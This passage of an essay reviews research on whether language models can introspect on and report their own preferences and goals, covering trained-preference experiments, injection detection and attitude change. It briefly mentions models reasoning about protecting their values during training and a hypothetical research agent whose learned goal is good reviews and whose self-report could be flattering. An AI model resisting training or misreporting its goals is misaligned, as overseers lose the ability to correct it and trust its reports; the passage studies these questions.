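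But a model can have an advantage over outsiders without representing anything about itself. It can predict the fifth word of its reply by beginning to compute the reply and reading off the word, much as people can "predict" their answer to 7 × 8 by working it out. Singh and colleagues raise this objection to an earlier study in which researchers trained models to predict their own behaviour. The clue task requires even less self-knowledge. Identical twins might be very good at guessing each other's clues because they make the same associations, even if neither could describe those associations.

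The ethical dilemmas are the most relevant to goals, because the choice depends on what the model treats as more important. Suppose a model chooses to tell a painful truth in 80% of cases after reasoning, but in only 40% when it has to answer at once. Asked to predict what it would choose after reasoning, it gives the truth a 70% chance. Naphade and colleagues measure the distance between two such sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

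KL(*p* ‖ *q*) = Σ *p*ᵢ × ln(*p*ᵢ / *q*ᵢ),

where *p* is the distribution after reasoning and *q* is the one to compare with it. In this example the prediction is about 0.03 away from the reasoned choices, while the immediate answers are about 0.33 away. The model GPT 5.2 showed this pattern, with predictions much closer to its reasoned choices than its immediate answers were.

GPT 5.2 may have predicted its considered choice simply by considering the dilemma better, which requires no knowledge of its own values. The more natural interpretation is that it knows where its reasoning will lead, but the first explanation draws on a study of another model, Qwen3 32B. Naphade and colleagues looked inside that model and found that asking for a prediction made it spread its attention more evenly over the text. In one example, this accounted for about 24% of the change in its answer. They suggest that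 the change in attention leads the model to analyse the dilemma more carefully.

### Reporting a learned preference

Researchers can test more directly whether a model knows its own goals by training it to have a new preference and asking it what the preference is. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained models on examples of choices that showed a broad tendency, such as seeking or avoiding risk. *Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) reports that the models could then describe the tendency with significant accuracy, although nobody had trained them to do so and they saw no examples when they answered. Liu and colleagues report that models acquire this self-knowledge early in such training, and that researchers have traced it to a single direction in a model's activations.

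No training text can have described these models as risk-seeking, because the tendency was new. But their original training text included human writing, in which people who make risky bets also tend to call themselves adventurous. Training a model to make risky bets could therefore also change how it describes itself, without the model examining itself.

Plunkett and colleagues ruled out this kind of association by making the preferences random. They invented 100 decision-makers, mostly borrowed from fiction, and gave each a type of purchase. Macbeth, for example, always chose between condos and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed in five attributes, and each attribute *i* had a random weight ωᵢ between −100 and 100. The character chose whichever option had the higher total

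Σ ωᵢ × *o*ᵢ,

where *o*ᵢ is the option's value for that attribute on a common scale. Suppose Macbeth gives ceiling height a weight of −80 and natural light a weight of 50. A bright condo with high ceilings (0.8 for light, 0.9 for height) scores 40 − 72 = −32, while a gloomy one with low ceilings (0.3 and 0.2) scores 15 − 16 = −1. If the other attributes are equal, Macbeth takes the gloomy one, and common sense would be no help in guessing why.

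They trained GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices for each character, without showing either model the weights. They then estimated the weights each model was using from new choices. In separate conversations, where the model couldn't see its choices, they asked how heavily it was weighing each attribute. The reported and actual weights correlated at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. Reports from the original models, which hadn't learned these preferences, correlated with the same weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

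Plunkett and colleagues then gave the models examples of accurate reports for half the characters. For the other half, the correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75, close to the highest found for people, about 0.80.

This is good evidence that the models could state preferences that drove their choices. Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models did this by introspecting. Training on the choices may have stored a fact about each preference that the model later recalled. The preferences also may not have been the model's *own*. The model learned to choose as Macbeth would, so its reports may describe Macbeth's tastes, as an estate agent can describe a client's. Betley and colleagues' experiment is less open to this doubt because they trained models to seek or avoid risk in their own choices, not a character's.

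*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) repeated Plunkett and colleagues' experiment with models of different sizes. Models with 4 and 8 billion weights learned to choose well, but their scores for reporting their preferences faithfully were clearly negative, so their reports were misleading. A model with 32 billion weights learned to choose well before it learned to report faithfully. Early in training, it scored 0.82 for its choices but only about 0.25 for the faithfulness of its reports. Later it scored 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained it to report anything.

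For a while, this model acted competently on a preference it couldn't describe, much like the key-collecting agent. The experiment also gives a clue to what changed. When the researchers removed the effects of the new training one layer after another, the version that reported its preferences well reacted five or six layers earlier than the version that didn't. They suggest that a preference has to move to the right place in the network before the model can report it, which would fit the finding that Claude's reports depend on its J-space.

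Cash and Oppenheimer, in *Worth the Weight*, studied preferences that nobody had deliberately trained. They asked 436 people and several models to choose between homes that differed in six attributes, and then report how much weight they had given each. GPT-4o's reports matched its choices significantly less well than people's reports matched theirs, while GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did as well as people or better. GPT-4o may still have had some of this ability, since in Plunkett and colleagues' experiments its reports of preferences they hadn't trained correlated with its choices at 0.46.

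Training text is a much more plausible explanation here than it was for random preferences. People have written a great deal about what buyers want in a home. A model that chose like a typical buyer, and then described a typical buyer when asked about itself, would seem to know its own preferences. Researchers could test this by asking GPT-5 to guess the weights behind another model's choices. If it guessed those as accurately as it reported its own, the study would not be evidence of privileged access.

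### Whether better reasoners report their goals better

Several of these results suggest that self-knowledge improves as models become more capable. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o in Cash and Oppenheimer's study, and only the largest model in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* learned to report its preferences. Opus 4 and 4.1, the most capable models Lindsey tested, did best in most of his experiments. *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* found that leading models released since early 2024 have become better at using their own confidence, although this is self-monitoring rather than knowledge of their goals.

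The pattern is not very regular, however. Apart from the two Opus models, success in Lindsey's main experiment wasn't strongly related to capability. None of the base models he tried reported injections more often than they raised false alarms, so later training seems to matter a great deal. GPT-4o-mini reported its preferences almost as accurately as the larger GPT-4o. On Introspect-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B scored highest at predicting words and ethical choices, ahead of newer models such as Gemini 3 Flash, and models that did well on one task didn't always do well on the others. Singh and colleagues add that if detecting injections were a measure of introspection, Llama 3.1 70B would be substantially more introspective than Lindsey's Claude models.

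Targeted training can also have a larger effect than any of these differences between models. Singh and colleagues mention work by Rivera and Africa, who trained a 32-billion-weight Qwen model to detect injections. It succeeded in 95.5% of cases and raised no false alarms. Neither that training nor Plunkett and colleagues' training in accurate reporting was meant to improve reasoning.

How well a model can report on itself therefore seems to depend partly on whether developers train it to. A developer who trained only for mathematics might end up with a strong reasoner that is poor at stating its own goals. But that weakness might not last, because the model with 32 billion weights learned to report its preferences when training rewarded only its choices. It would help to know whether further training in mathematics alone also teaches a model to report preferences it already has.

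This evidence concerns simple preferences, such as those about purchases and risks. A research agent might have learned the goal of getting good reviews from thousands of different tasks in which good reviews and good research usually coincided. Nobody would know in advance what the agent's goal was, and its training text would supply a flattering answer. Accurate reports of preferences about condos make it more plausible that a model could report such a goal, but they don't show how often its report would be true.

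### Questioning and revising a goal

There is much less evidence on whether models can evaluate their goals. GPT-4o could report a strong dislike of high ceilings, but this doesn't show whether it could judge if the dislike was reasonable. It had no opportunity to do so while choosing, because the prompt allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer.

Models weigh values when someone presents them with a dilemma, as in Introspect-Bench. But a model can rank honesty above kindness in someone else's dilemma by drawing on what people have written about such cases, without applying that ranking to its own goals. In counterfactual reflection training, Anthropic supplied the principles, so that isn't an example of a model questioning its goals unprompted either.

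*Kernels of Selfhood* (2025) tested whether writing an essay about Vladimir Putin would change GPT-4o's view of him without any instruction to change it. The model wrote either a favourable or a hostile essay and then evaluated him. In some trials, the prompt gave it an apparent choice about which essay to write. When it had this choice, its overall evaluations were more positive after a favourable essay and more negative after a hostile one than when it didn't. People, too, often defend a position more firmly if they feel that they chose it.

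Choice had a small effect, at least on one question. When GPT-4o judged whether Putin was visionary or short-sighted, its answer moved by about 1.5 standard deviations depending on whether the essay was favourable or hostile. Having a choice added only about 0.24 after favourable essays and made no significant difference after hostile ones.

GPT-4o therefore changed an expressed attitude partly because of how it had come to write the essay. But an attitude to a politician isn't a goal, and shifting that attitude towards what it had just written looks more like rationalisation than evaluation. The change also can't have outlasted the conversation. The training-text explanation fits well, since human writing is full of people who defend what they have chosen. The model could behave this way by continuing a conversation as a person might, without copying anything written about AI systems.

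Models of similar ability also differ in whether they reason about protecting their values during training, though an agent can protect a goal it has never questioned.

Researchers have a harder time ruling out that a model is repeating its training text when it evaluates its goals than when it reports them. Plunkett and colleagues knew the weights behind a model's choices, so they could tell whether its reports were right. If a model writes that it has begun to doubt the point of its work, researchers have nothing comparable to check that against. The training text includes work by philosophers who question the purpose of life and stories about machines that reject the purpose they were built for, and a model could write a moving passage of either kind without questioning any of its own goals.

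A better test would check whether the doubt changes what the model pursues. Researchers could give a model two random preferences that sometimes conflict, such as for gloomy condos and for homes that are easy to resell, and have it make many purchases without telling it about the conflict. The doubt would have had an effect if the model pointed out the conflict, settled on one preference and kept to that decision in later sessions. Random preferences would work better than familiar ones like greed or cruelty, because people have written so much against those that a model could condemn them from memory. To test the view that capable agents will come to reflect on their goals, the work would have to be long and difficult enough to give the model a reason to step back. Even a model that passed would only have judged one preference by another, which is all Hume thought people could do.
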